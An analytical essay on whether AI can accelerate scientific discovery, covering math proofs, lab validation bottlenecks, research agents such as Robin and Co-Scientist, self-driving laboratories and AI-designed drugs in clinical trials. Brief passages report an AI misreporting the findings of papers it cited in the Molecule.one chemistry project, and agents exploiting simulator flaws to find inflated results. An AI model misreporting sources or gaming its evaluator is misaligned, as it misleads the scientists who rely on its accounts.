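Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* argued in early 2025 that AI would not deliver the compressed century of discoveries that Amodei predicts, and that current trends would instead lead to "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf recalls that he could answer any exam question as a student but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks great scientists ask questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, but that developers are building the kind of student he was when they judge AI by questions with known answers.

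Wolf's claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts no longer holds up well. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. But Wolf also predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and he said in advance that this would not count. A proof answers a question that somebody else has set, so solving even the Riemann hypothesis does not refute him.

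New methods come closer to his standard. In mathematics, he would accept discovering links between unrelated fields that open up a new area of research. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge credits Claude with important ideas for combining existing techniques, but nobody can tell whether those ideas open a new area until people understand the proof.

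Jared Lichtman, Tao and others have published a method, suggested by output from GPT-5.4 Pro, for studying sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. They think mathematicians had overlooked it since Erdős's 1935 paper. The method has many applications beyond the original problem. People had to recognise the output's value, as they did with FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. FunSearch's researchers noticed a symmetry in a program the system had written and used that symmetry to improve the search (*AI Finds A Way* (2026)).

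None of these cases shows an AI posing an important new question. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute supplied the famous problems, OpenAI gave its model 4,000 more, and the physicists chose their own. This is only weak evidence that AI cannot pose such questions, because people asked these systems for answers. Some agents, such as Sakana's AI Scientist, do choose their own research ideas, though its best-known success is a workshop paper. Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it has not read about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits this is difficult, because most models train on nearly everything people have written.

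AI might speed up mathematics without this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question and letting the model work. Mathematicians already have thousands of good questions and can write more, so AI could work on them for years. Wolf, however, is concerned with questions that nobody has asked yet.

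Wolf's own example from biology is CRISPR. It was first explained as a bacterial immune system in 2005, though Wolf writes that scientists had regarded it as one since the 1980s and that 25 years passed before Doudna and Charpentier thought of using it to edit genes. Turning a known cutting mechanism into a tool is also a matter of connecting facts, which AI now does well in mathematics. Mojica's decision to pursue the unexplained repeats is a better example of what Wolf means, and no result so far tests whether an AI would have made that decision.

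## What changes when a discovery needs a laboratory?

A computer can check a formal proof in minutes at almost no cost, but checking a claim about cells or molecules requires an experiment, which takes equipment, materials and time. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of each additional hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of testing it stays high unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without deeper changes, they write, "automated ideation will merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". They work at Google DeepMind, which builds systems that produce hypotheses, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this limit.

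### Cheap guesses and scarce tests

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and one in ten turns out to be right, so it makes ten discoveries. An AI then supplies 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality. The laboratory still tests 100 and still makes ten discoveries. The AI helps only if it can pick out the better hypotheses. If one in five of those tested is right, the laboratory makes 20 discoveries, and if all of them are right it makes 100. With the same testing capacity, better guessing can therefore multiply the number of discoveries by at most 1 divided by the original success rate, which here means ten. (An AI could also propose hypotheses that matter more when they are right, and this limit does not cover that.)

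In protein design, a binder is a small protein that latches onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the binders designed by two of its models worked, averaged over 15 targets, with rates for single targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Better guessing could at most raise that typical rate to 100%, which would yield seven to ten times as many working binders per test. Anthropic's models yielded roughly 1.3 to 2 times as many.

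Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, so the success rate does not depend on Anthropic's own laboratory work. Most of the targets were standard ones that protein designers had studied extensively, and a new target might be harder. Protein engineers used to spend months designing a binder for one target. Claude was faster and needed little human help after the first prompt. But making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, whatever software is used to design them.

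The gap between what AI predicts and what laboratories test is much wider for new materials. In 2023, a Google algorithm identified 2.2 million new crystals, according to Northwestern University's science magazine Helix (2026). In a separate project, Montoya and his co-authors took an AI's predictions, removed compounds with rare or toxic elements, chose six to make, and reported one new crystal.

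### Can a computer stand in for the experiment?

An AI could avoid the laboratory if it could test its hypotheses on existing data, such as the millions of patient records that hospitals hold. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of what happened establish correlations rather than causes. If patients who took a certain drug recovered more often, the drug may have worked, or doctors may have given it mainly to patients who were less ill. To find out which, researchers usually have to give the drug to some patients and not to others. Existing data also describe past conditions, so they are a poor guide to a molecule nobody has made before. They can still help an AI discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays for a test.

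Simulations let an AI change one thing and see what follows. Chemists already simulate how a drug molecule sits in a protein, and battery researchers simulate whether a new electrolyte would be stable. But simulations are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding their flaws. An agent searching a simulator for the strongest alloy may find the one whose strength the simulator most overestimates. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to choose which experiments are worth running.

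AI does make those filters much cheaper. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis, published from 2000 to early 2025. Where AI replaced scientific computing, such as physical simulations, it cut the cost of computing about 600-fold on average. It was also more accurate in roughly half of those comparisons from 2020 to 2024. Where AI replaced ordinary statistics, it was usually more accurate but cost about ten times as much to run.

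The gains differed widely by field. AI was both better and cheaper in 38% of the comparisons in earth and space sciences but in only 8% of those in the life sciences, partly because life scientists mostly compared AI with statistics, which was already cheap. All of these comparisons used existing data, so they measure how well AI predicts known results, and predictions about untested compounds still have to be tested.

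### Robin and Co-Scientist

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two research agents whose biomedical hypotheses had been tested in laboratories. The non-profit FutureHouse built one, Robin, and Google built the other, Co-Scientist.

| System | Question | AI's proposal | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease | Use drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris | Ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tested on cells |
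| Co-Scientist | Find targets for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring (Stanford) | Proteins that affect how cells package their DNA, and the cancer drug vorinostat | Vorinostat reduced one sign of the disease process by 91% in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Co-Scientist | Find a use for an existing drug in acute myeloid leukaemia (Houston Methodist) | A drug already in use for something else | Computer analysis and laboratory experiments supported it |
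| Co-Scientist | Explain how genes for antibiotic resistance spread (Imperial College London) | A mechanism by which bacteria pass on genes | It matched a finding the Imperial team had made but not yet published |

Robin works in a loop. It searches the literature, proposes a way to treat the disease and plans an experiment. People carry out the experiment, an agent called Finch analyses the data, and Robin suggests what to try next. In the preprint *Robin* (2025), FutureHouse's researchers say the result combines insights already in the literature. Others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the "wet" form of the disease, in which blood vessels grow where they should not. According to the preprint, Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on clearing debris. Finch relied heavily on prompts written by experts, so people still did some of the analysis work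 by writing instructions instead of reading data. The evidence for ripasudil came from cells in a dish, so it is of little use in predicting whether the drug would save anyone's sight.

Co-Scientist automates less of the research loop and focuses more on debating hypotheses. Six specialised agents, supervised by a seventh, generate, debate and rank them, according to R&D World. Google compares the process to a tournament. Scientists set the goal, give feedback along the way and run the experiments. SAPO 24's *Google cria co-cientista de IA que colabora com cientistas biomédicos* lists the partners who checked the hypotheses, and Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) gives the result for vorinostat.

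The 91% figure refers to changes in the structure of chromatin, the material that packages DNA, after the researchers exposed the tissue to a protein that promotes scarring. It does not mean 91% less scarring, and nobody measured it in a patient.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Such hypotheses are unusually easy to test because a laboratory can buy an existing drug, whereas a new molecule may take months to make, and doctors already know something about the drug's side effects. The two systems therefore did well on the kind of question where validation slows discovery least.

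The Imperial case differs because the experiments were already finished, and Co-Scientist only had to reach the same idea. Comparing the time it took with the years the Imperial team spent on the problem would be wrong, because the team spent much of that time showing that the idea was right. Any claimed speed-up for a research agent needs the same scrutiny, because reaching a validated result can take hundreds of times as long as reaching a hypothesis.

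In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen disputed the credit, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, *The New York Times* reported the same month. If the group is right, Claude's contribution built on years of human laboratory work, and the time Claude spent is a poor measure of how long the whole discovery took.

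### A new reaction in 31 days

Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, went further by letting AI choose the research topic. They connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's platform, which combines chemistry models with a robotic laboratory. The researchers gave it a brief, much as a supervisor might give one to a doctoral student. It was to look for valuable new reagents that make new reactions possible, and the whole process had to take place in a single container to keep costs down. ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives the dates:

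| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 October | The project starts |
| Within three days | Gemini and Maria produce an idea and a detailed plan |
| 12 October | Maria plans 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjust the plan |
| 14 October | The robots begin |
| About 20 October | Maria finishes analysing the data |
| Late October | Chemists find out what went wrong, and the AI and the chemists run further rounds |
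| 1 November | The team confirms that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds |

The idea was to join two common building blocks of drug molecules with a carbon–carbon bond by removing a single nitrogen atom. Chemists call such precise changes skeletal editing. These reactions are useful because many drugs contain the resulting structures, which often take several steps to make.

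The first round nearly failed. It produced some promising intermediate compounds, but the nitrogen atom did not move. Chemists tested the products and found that two ingredients, present in almost all 384 experiments, reacted badly with each other, which neither the AI nor the people had noticed beforehand. One experiment had left out that pairing, and it worked. After the chemists ran some more checks, Gemini and Maria planned a new round with a replacement ingredient. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, followed by six of seven in the final test of the one-container process, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports.

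The team ended up with 52 compounds, according to Inc. Russia, and the method uses a reagent more than ten times cheaper than the specialised alternative. Of these compounds, 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* names as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. Those 39 are new to buyers of these catalogues but may not be useful to them. Nobody has yet shown that the process works at industrial scale, and the evidence so far is a preprint by the two companies.

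They describe the work as "near-autonomous", which seems fair for the planning but less so for the troubleshooting. Chemists corrected the plan, diagnosed the failure and carried out part of the validation. The AI also misreported the findings of some papers it cited. Stan Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, hopes that AI will eventually run thousands of such cycles, but there would be too few chemists to give each cycle as much help as this one needed.

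Most of the 31 days went on running experiments, finding out why they had failed and trying again. Maria needed only half an hour to plan the 384 experiments, so the project would still have taken 31 days if an AI had planned them instantly. Getting a worthwhile research idea in three days may have saved a lot of time, but nobody knows how long chemists would have taken to find the same reaction.

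The project is relevant to Wolf's doubt that AI can choose its own questions. Gemini and Maria selected a problem and an approach to it, and experienced chemists thought the result worth pursuing. But skeletal editing was already a well-known goal, and Gemini and Maria worked within a brief, which Mojica did not have when he began to study the CRISPR repeats.

An earlier project with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave people more say. OpenAI says chemists wrote the prompts that steered and graded the model's ideas, chose which proposals to test, made limited corrections, helped with basic laboratory tasks and independently confirmed the final result. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic, a difficult version of the Chan–Lam coupling reaction, which forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. It also suggested that a mild oxidant would improve the yield and reduce side products. According to R&D World, the preprint reported that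 one such oxidant, TEMPO, did both, and that a cheaper related compound worked about as well.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Maria's laboratory is an example of a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The work goes round in a cycle of four steps:

1. *Design.* A program picks the next materials or conditions to try.
2. *Make.* Robots measure out ingredients, mix them and heat them.
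3. *Test.* Instruments measure what came out, such as its strength or chemical composition.
4. *Analyse.* A program interprets the measurements and uses them to improve the next design.

Radical AI, a New York company, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day this way, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The system can plan the next experiment while it measures the last sample. It also records failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish these, so other laboratories often repeat them unknowingly.

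Twenty-five a day is fast for a laboratory, but Radical AI's software screens billions of compositions. At 25 a day, one laboratory would need about 240 years to make 2.2 million materials, the number of crystals Google predicted. A thousand laboratories would need about three months. Alloys and crystals require different equipment, and nobody wants to make all 2.2 million, but these figures give a rough idea of how many laboratories it would take for testing to keep up with prediction. Radical AI raised $55 million in one funding round and a reported $60 million in the next to build its laboratory, which is still not fully automatic.

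Robots perform some tasks much better than others. At Radical AI, they make every sample and run most of the instruments without help, but they still need some human help to pull a sample apart to test its strength, and scientists guide the analysis of images. Attempts to make a material can also fail. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind used an AI-run laboratory to try to make 57 specified materials, and it produced 36, ITHome reports.

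Small mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in writing. Ryan Kosai, chief technology officer of the company Potato, told R&D World that getting volumes only 95% right can invalidate a whole experiment. His company therefore uses a language model to propose ideas, but controls volumes and robot movements with conventional software that gives the same result every time.

Laboratories also have to decide what an agent may do without asking. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses and interprets measurements, while separate checks authorise any action that changes the state of the laboratory. In a search for the best oxidant for making an organic dye, the agent submitted samples to an instrument that separates mixtures and weighs their molecules, flagged failed experiments and ranked the oxidants. Its ranking agreed with a conventional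 program's, and chemists confirmed its reading of the data.

The experiment also tested how much a well-chosen order of measurements helps, using a simulation that replayed the archived results. The agent reached the best condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. That is about half as many measurements, but each would still take the instrument just as long. Random order is also a weak baseline, because a chemist would hardly choose measurements that way.

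Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, says that existing laboratories rely on people to handle many small details, so automating one part creates a new bottleneck next to it. His company avoided some of these bottlenecks by designing its laboratory and AI together. A university that adds one robot to an ordinary laboratory should expect a smaller benefit.

Even a perfect self-driving laboratory would cover only part of the path to a new material. Joseph Krause, Radical AI's chief executive, calls processing and manufacturing the biggest bottleneck in his field, and these phases account for much of the 10 to 20 years that a new material usually takes. An alloy that performs well in a small sample may crack when a factory casts it by the tonne. Radical AI has not started on manufacturing, but Krause hopes to reduce discovery and tests of manufacturability to a couple of weeks.

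### Written advice and skilled hands

Where no robot can do the job, an AI can tell a person what to do. How well this works depends on how far written advice can replace experience at the bench. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 153 novices, some of whom had help from mid-2025 AI models. Those with help did not differ significantly from the others on the main outcome.

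### Which fields should speed up most?

Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be "highly jagged", with the fastest gains in fields where a computer can check the answer. Google's own releases fit this pattern. *Nature* published a paper on ERA, a Google system that writes and scores thousands of programs, on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. According to Tech Times, ERA produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. ERA could test each attempt against existing data, so it needed no laboratory work, whereas Co-Scientist's partners had to grow liver tissue to test one drug.

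Jones thought the gains from AI might be modest in particle physics. Testing a new theory may require a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which takes years to build, and physicists already compete for time on the few that exist. Materials science also faces shortages, such as of the rare earth elements used in strong magnets, whose supply depends on a few countries.

The order of fields could change if tests become cheaper, as genome sequencing did by several orders of magnitude. To make better use of existing laboratories, Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which AI agents and scientists bid for scarce equipment and can sell negative results, so that others do not pay to repeat a failure. An agent would have to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the price of testing it, which is hard even for experienced scientists because nobody can reliably predict which results will matter.

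A new drug faces delays both in the laboratory and afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues call a new molecule proposed by an AI agent "merely" a starting point for clinical testing that can take a decade.

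## Can AI shorten the road from drug candidate to approved medicine?

Data on commercialisation are better for medicines than for most products, because companies and regulators record when each drug enters a stage of development and whether it passes. Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it on cells and animals. If it still looks promising, it goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

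*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average durations for the whole path, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives newer averages for trials and review, from 2011 to 2020. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated success rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The trial sizes below are the FDA's, listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

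| Stage | Purpose | Years, older average | Years, 2011–2020 | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a target and a molecule | 4.5 | – | – |
| Preclinical tests | Check the molecule in cells and animals | 1 | – | – |
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 1.5 | 2.3 | 47.3% |
| Phase II | First signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | 2.5 | 3.6 | 28.0% |
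| Phase III | Proof that it works, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 2.5 | 3.3 | 55.0% |
| Review | The regulator's decision (the older figure runs to launch) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives an overall rate of 6.7%, so about 15 drugs enter Phase I for each one that reaches the market. The overall rate ranges from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases.

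### What faster laboratory work would save

Adding 5.5 years for discovery and preclinical tests, from the older averages, to 10.5 years for trials and review, from the newer ones, gives a total of 16 years. If AI made the first part five times as fast, that part would take 1.1 years and the whole path 11.6, making the path 1.4 times as fast. If the first part took no time, the path would be 1.5 times as fast.

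Higher success rates would reduce the time and money spent on failures, but they would not bring a successful drug to patients any sooner, because that drug would have passed anyway. One way to measure the effect on time is to add up the years that all candidates, including failures, spend in development per approval. The table assumes that a failed drug spends as long in each phase as a successful one.

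| Scenario | Years for a successful drug | Years of development per approval, failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | 150 |
| Preclinical work five times as fast | 11.6 | 84 |
| The same, and Phase II success doubles to 56% | 11.6 | 46 |

The last column matters to patients too, because a disease may have no treatment until one of several candidates is approved. A company testing ten independent candidates at once has about a 50% chance of at least one approval at today's success rates. Doubling Phase II success would raise that to 76%.

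AI could save more time when a drug depends on a new technology. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years from the start of a technology to its first approved drug, about the same as for CRISPR. The median time from first trial to approval was eight years. If AI made basic research instant, those eight years would remain, so the full path could be up to 4.5 times as fast.

### Eroom's law

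Drugs have become more expensive to develop even as chemists' tools have improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug had roughly doubled every nine years, a rate that amounts to a sixteenfold rise in 36 years. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug.

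They blame much of the rise on trials, where companies pay more to recruit and monitor patients and handle the administration. A new drug also has to improve on the existing ones, which keep getting better. Chancellor adds that companies may have found the easiest drugs first. Chancellor reports that a 2014 analysis put the chance of a drug getting from Phase I to market at 10.4%, or about ten candidates per approval, and that companies now need about 15.

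Some of that decline may be healthy. The share of drugs passing Phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop the weak ones before paying for larger trials. But Phase III success rates have also slipped, and failures at that stage cost the most.

Eroom's law held even as computers and robots made it far cheaper to design and screen molecules. Jones's model predicts this result when only one group of tasks improves. AI could do better than those tools if it helped researchers choose better targets, because a drug aimed at the wrong protein fails in Phase II no matter how good the molecule is.

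### Would stronger drugs need shorter trials?

A drug that entered Phase I in December 2026 and took the usual 10.5 years would reach the market in 2037. Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years therefore depends on much faster trials. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, for example, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, and only a huge study can show whether the benefit is real. He expects drugs that clearly work to take about a year from start to finish, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which were approved in nine months.

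Statistics supports part of this. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and *d* is the drug's effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much patients differ from one another. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16/d².

With that many patients, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. (The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%.) A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 people per group, while a drug with four times the effect, *d* = 0.8, needs only 25, a sixteenth as many.

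Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, disputes the conclusion. In a 2026 interview, Amodei suggested that better drugs might shorten trials to a year. Teslo's response, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes to run. The two are partly related, since the formula shows that a stronger drug needs fewer patients, who take less time to recruit. But the formula includes only the size of the effect, not how confident researchers are that the drug works. If AI made them 95% sure that a drug had a weak effect, they would still need 400 people per group to show it.

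Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed partly with AI, shows how far a strong effect goes. In one Phase III trial, 71.4% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 10.7% on placebo and 32.1% on apremilast, an older pill, according to Takeda (2026), the company developing it. For two percentages *p*₁ and *p*₂, written as fractions, the equivalent rule is

n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

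By this calculation, a trial would need about 7 patients per group to show that zasocitinib beats the placebo, and 22 per group to show that it beats apremilast. The results in Takeda's application to the FDA come from nearly 3,000 patients.

Larger trials are needed partly to detect rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 25 people on the drug has only a 2.5% chance of including at least one such case. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 people. These numbers are the same however well the drug works, though regulators may accept more uncertainty about harm when a disease is deadly and the drug is very effective.

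Follow-up also takes time, even when a drug works well, as the Casgevy trial showed. Teslo gives a harder example, osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers can test drugs for it on an unusually reliable rat model, and in the figures she uses, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet companies have only two osteoporosis candidates in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare even in people at high risk, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

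A much stronger osteoporosis drug could be tested in a smaller trial. Suppose 6% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. By the rule for percentages, a trial needs about 2,400 people per group if the drug prevents 30% of those fractures, and about 240 if it prevents 80%. The company could finish the trial in one year by enrolling roughly three times as many people, but it would not learn whether their bones stayed strong in the third year.

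Manufacturing can delay even an effective drug. The antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months from its first trial to European authorisation, and its developers had to adjust the production process several times, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

Evidence from past drugs suggests that better-targeted treatments move faster, but nowhere near as fast as Amodei hopes. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that cancer drugs with a personalised strategy, which usually means choosing patients whose tumours have a particular marker, spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Regulators took about six months to review either kind. The FDA gives some promising drugs for serious diseases "breakthrough" or "fast track" status.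 *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that drugs for rare diseases took 7.2 years in trials if they had either status and 8.2 years if they had neither. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a drug's strength, because the groups also differed in other ways.

### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were fast

In European records, medicines for infectious diseases spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, while the Pfizer–BioNTech and Janssen vaccines took eight months.

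The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine prevented about 95% of COVID-19 cases, but its main trial still enrolled more than 43,000 people because only a small fraction of them would catch the disease within a few months. The main analysis counted 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The trial collected these cases quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect as many.

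Other conditions helped. Scientists had already completed much of stage one through years of work on mRNA and related coronaviruses. Governments paid for doses and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could manufacture during the trials. Companies overlapped trial phases, volunteers were plentiful, and regulators examined data as it arrived. The first US decisions were also emergency authorisations, based on a median follow-up of about two months. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in August 2021.

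The vaccines show that a trial programme can take less than a year when everyone involved gives it priority and the outcome appears quickly. But regulators and hospitals prioritised only a handful of products. Amodei's forecast depends on many drugs going through trials at the same time, and they cannot all get priority.

Amodei thinks even nine months was too slow and that two would have been better. An earlier decision could have saved many lives, but with less evidence about safety. Longer trials, though, would still have missed some problems. The Janssen vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder in a few people per million doses, too few for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

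### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its tracker on 18 November. People disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered or AI-designed, because AI may have found the target, designed the molecule or only predicted how the molecule would behave.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the stronger examples of AI speeding up drug development. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. One of Insilico's AI systems identified the protein TNIK as the target, and another generated and improved the molecule, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that getting from target to optimised molecule took about 18 months instead of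 the usual four to five years. Saving roughly three years makes a 16-year path about 1.2 times as fast.

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, an early test of whether a drug works, had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients taking 60 mg daily could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after a full breath than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial was small and short for a disease that worsens over years, and the researchers called for larger, longer trials.

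In September 2026, the first patient received rentosertib in Phase III. The trial is due to compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks, measuring how fast their lung capacity declines. If half of them receive the drug, then by the first sample-size rule the trial can detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations, so it could succeed even if the drug's benefit is modest. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", which would mean 2029 or 2030 (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

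Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to reaching patients. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it with physics-based simulation and machine learning, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion. After two successful Phase III trials, it beat Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target, in a head-to-head trial. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. In the first two trials, serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib than on placebo, at 3.0% against less than 1%, though Takeda says it found no new safety signals. Takeda also says the FDA is reviewing the drug under its priority scheme and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

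Approval would show that AI can help design a very good molecule. It would be weak evidence that AI can find new biology, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking this target treats psoriasis. Rivals are also close behind. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that another company's pill for the same target cleared the skin completely in more than 40% of patients after 24 weeks, although results from separate trials are hard to compare.

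Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet created in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, has had plenty of money but has yet to report a trial. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, nobody had taken any of its drugs as of August 2026, and it expected to start its first human trial by the end of the year. On 17 November it announced a further $5 billion in funding, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still spoke of moving the first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs (2026)). The five years since its founding are about the normal time for discovery and preclinical work, but the company spent part of that time building its software, and its later drugs may come faster.

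Several early candidates have failed or been discontinued. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that its developers dropped after Phase I despite a good safety record. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data looked weak.

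*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the best-known count of successes and failures, by Jayatunga and colleagues. In that count, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) passed Phase I and 4 of 10 (40%) passed Phase II. Chancellor's rates for all drugs are 47% and 28%. Ten drugs is too few to tell whether AI helps in Phase II, the stage where most drugs fail, because the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

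*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes the pattern as evidence that AI makes better molecules but does not yet choose better targets. Phase I mainly tests whether the body tolerates and absorbs a molecule, and Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. But even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Small companies with few drugs may also be slower to abandon one after Phase I. Rentosertib's Phase III trial will be a more demanding test because, according to its lead investigator, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

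### Making the trials themselves faster

Halving the time for trials and review would save 5.25 years, almost as much as doing all the laboratory work instantly. This seems possible, since Phase III takes 3.3 years on average but the main result for zasocitinib came after 16 weeks of treatment. Much of the remaining time goes to finding hospitals, recruiting patients one by one, collecting data and preparing the application.

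AI can already do some of that work, including drafting documents for regulators, suggesting trial sites, matching patients to trials and processing the data. Teslo expects only marginal gains from this unless the rules change too. Tomašev and colleagues think AI could improve recruitment, but better matching does not solve the problem that some people distrust medical research or live far from a trial site. More precise medicine could slow recruitment, because a drug for one genetic subtype of a disease has fewer eligible patients.

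One reform Teslo proposes is to copy Australia's system for early trials. An Australian ethics committee reviews the science and safety, and the researchers then only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, the FDA and an ethics board both review a Phase I trial before it starts. People in the industry told her in informal interviews that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast.

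She also wants more surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict a benefit before it appears. A trial could measure bone density, for example, instead of waiting for fractures. AI can search for such markers, but a drug may improve a marker without helping the patient, so researchers first need data from trials that measured both. Getting the evidence for bone density to regulators and through their process took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered company data, weak funding and a slow, opaque procedure more than on the science.

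Shorter trials would also change which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints, than in solid tumours, where it does so about half the time. The study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

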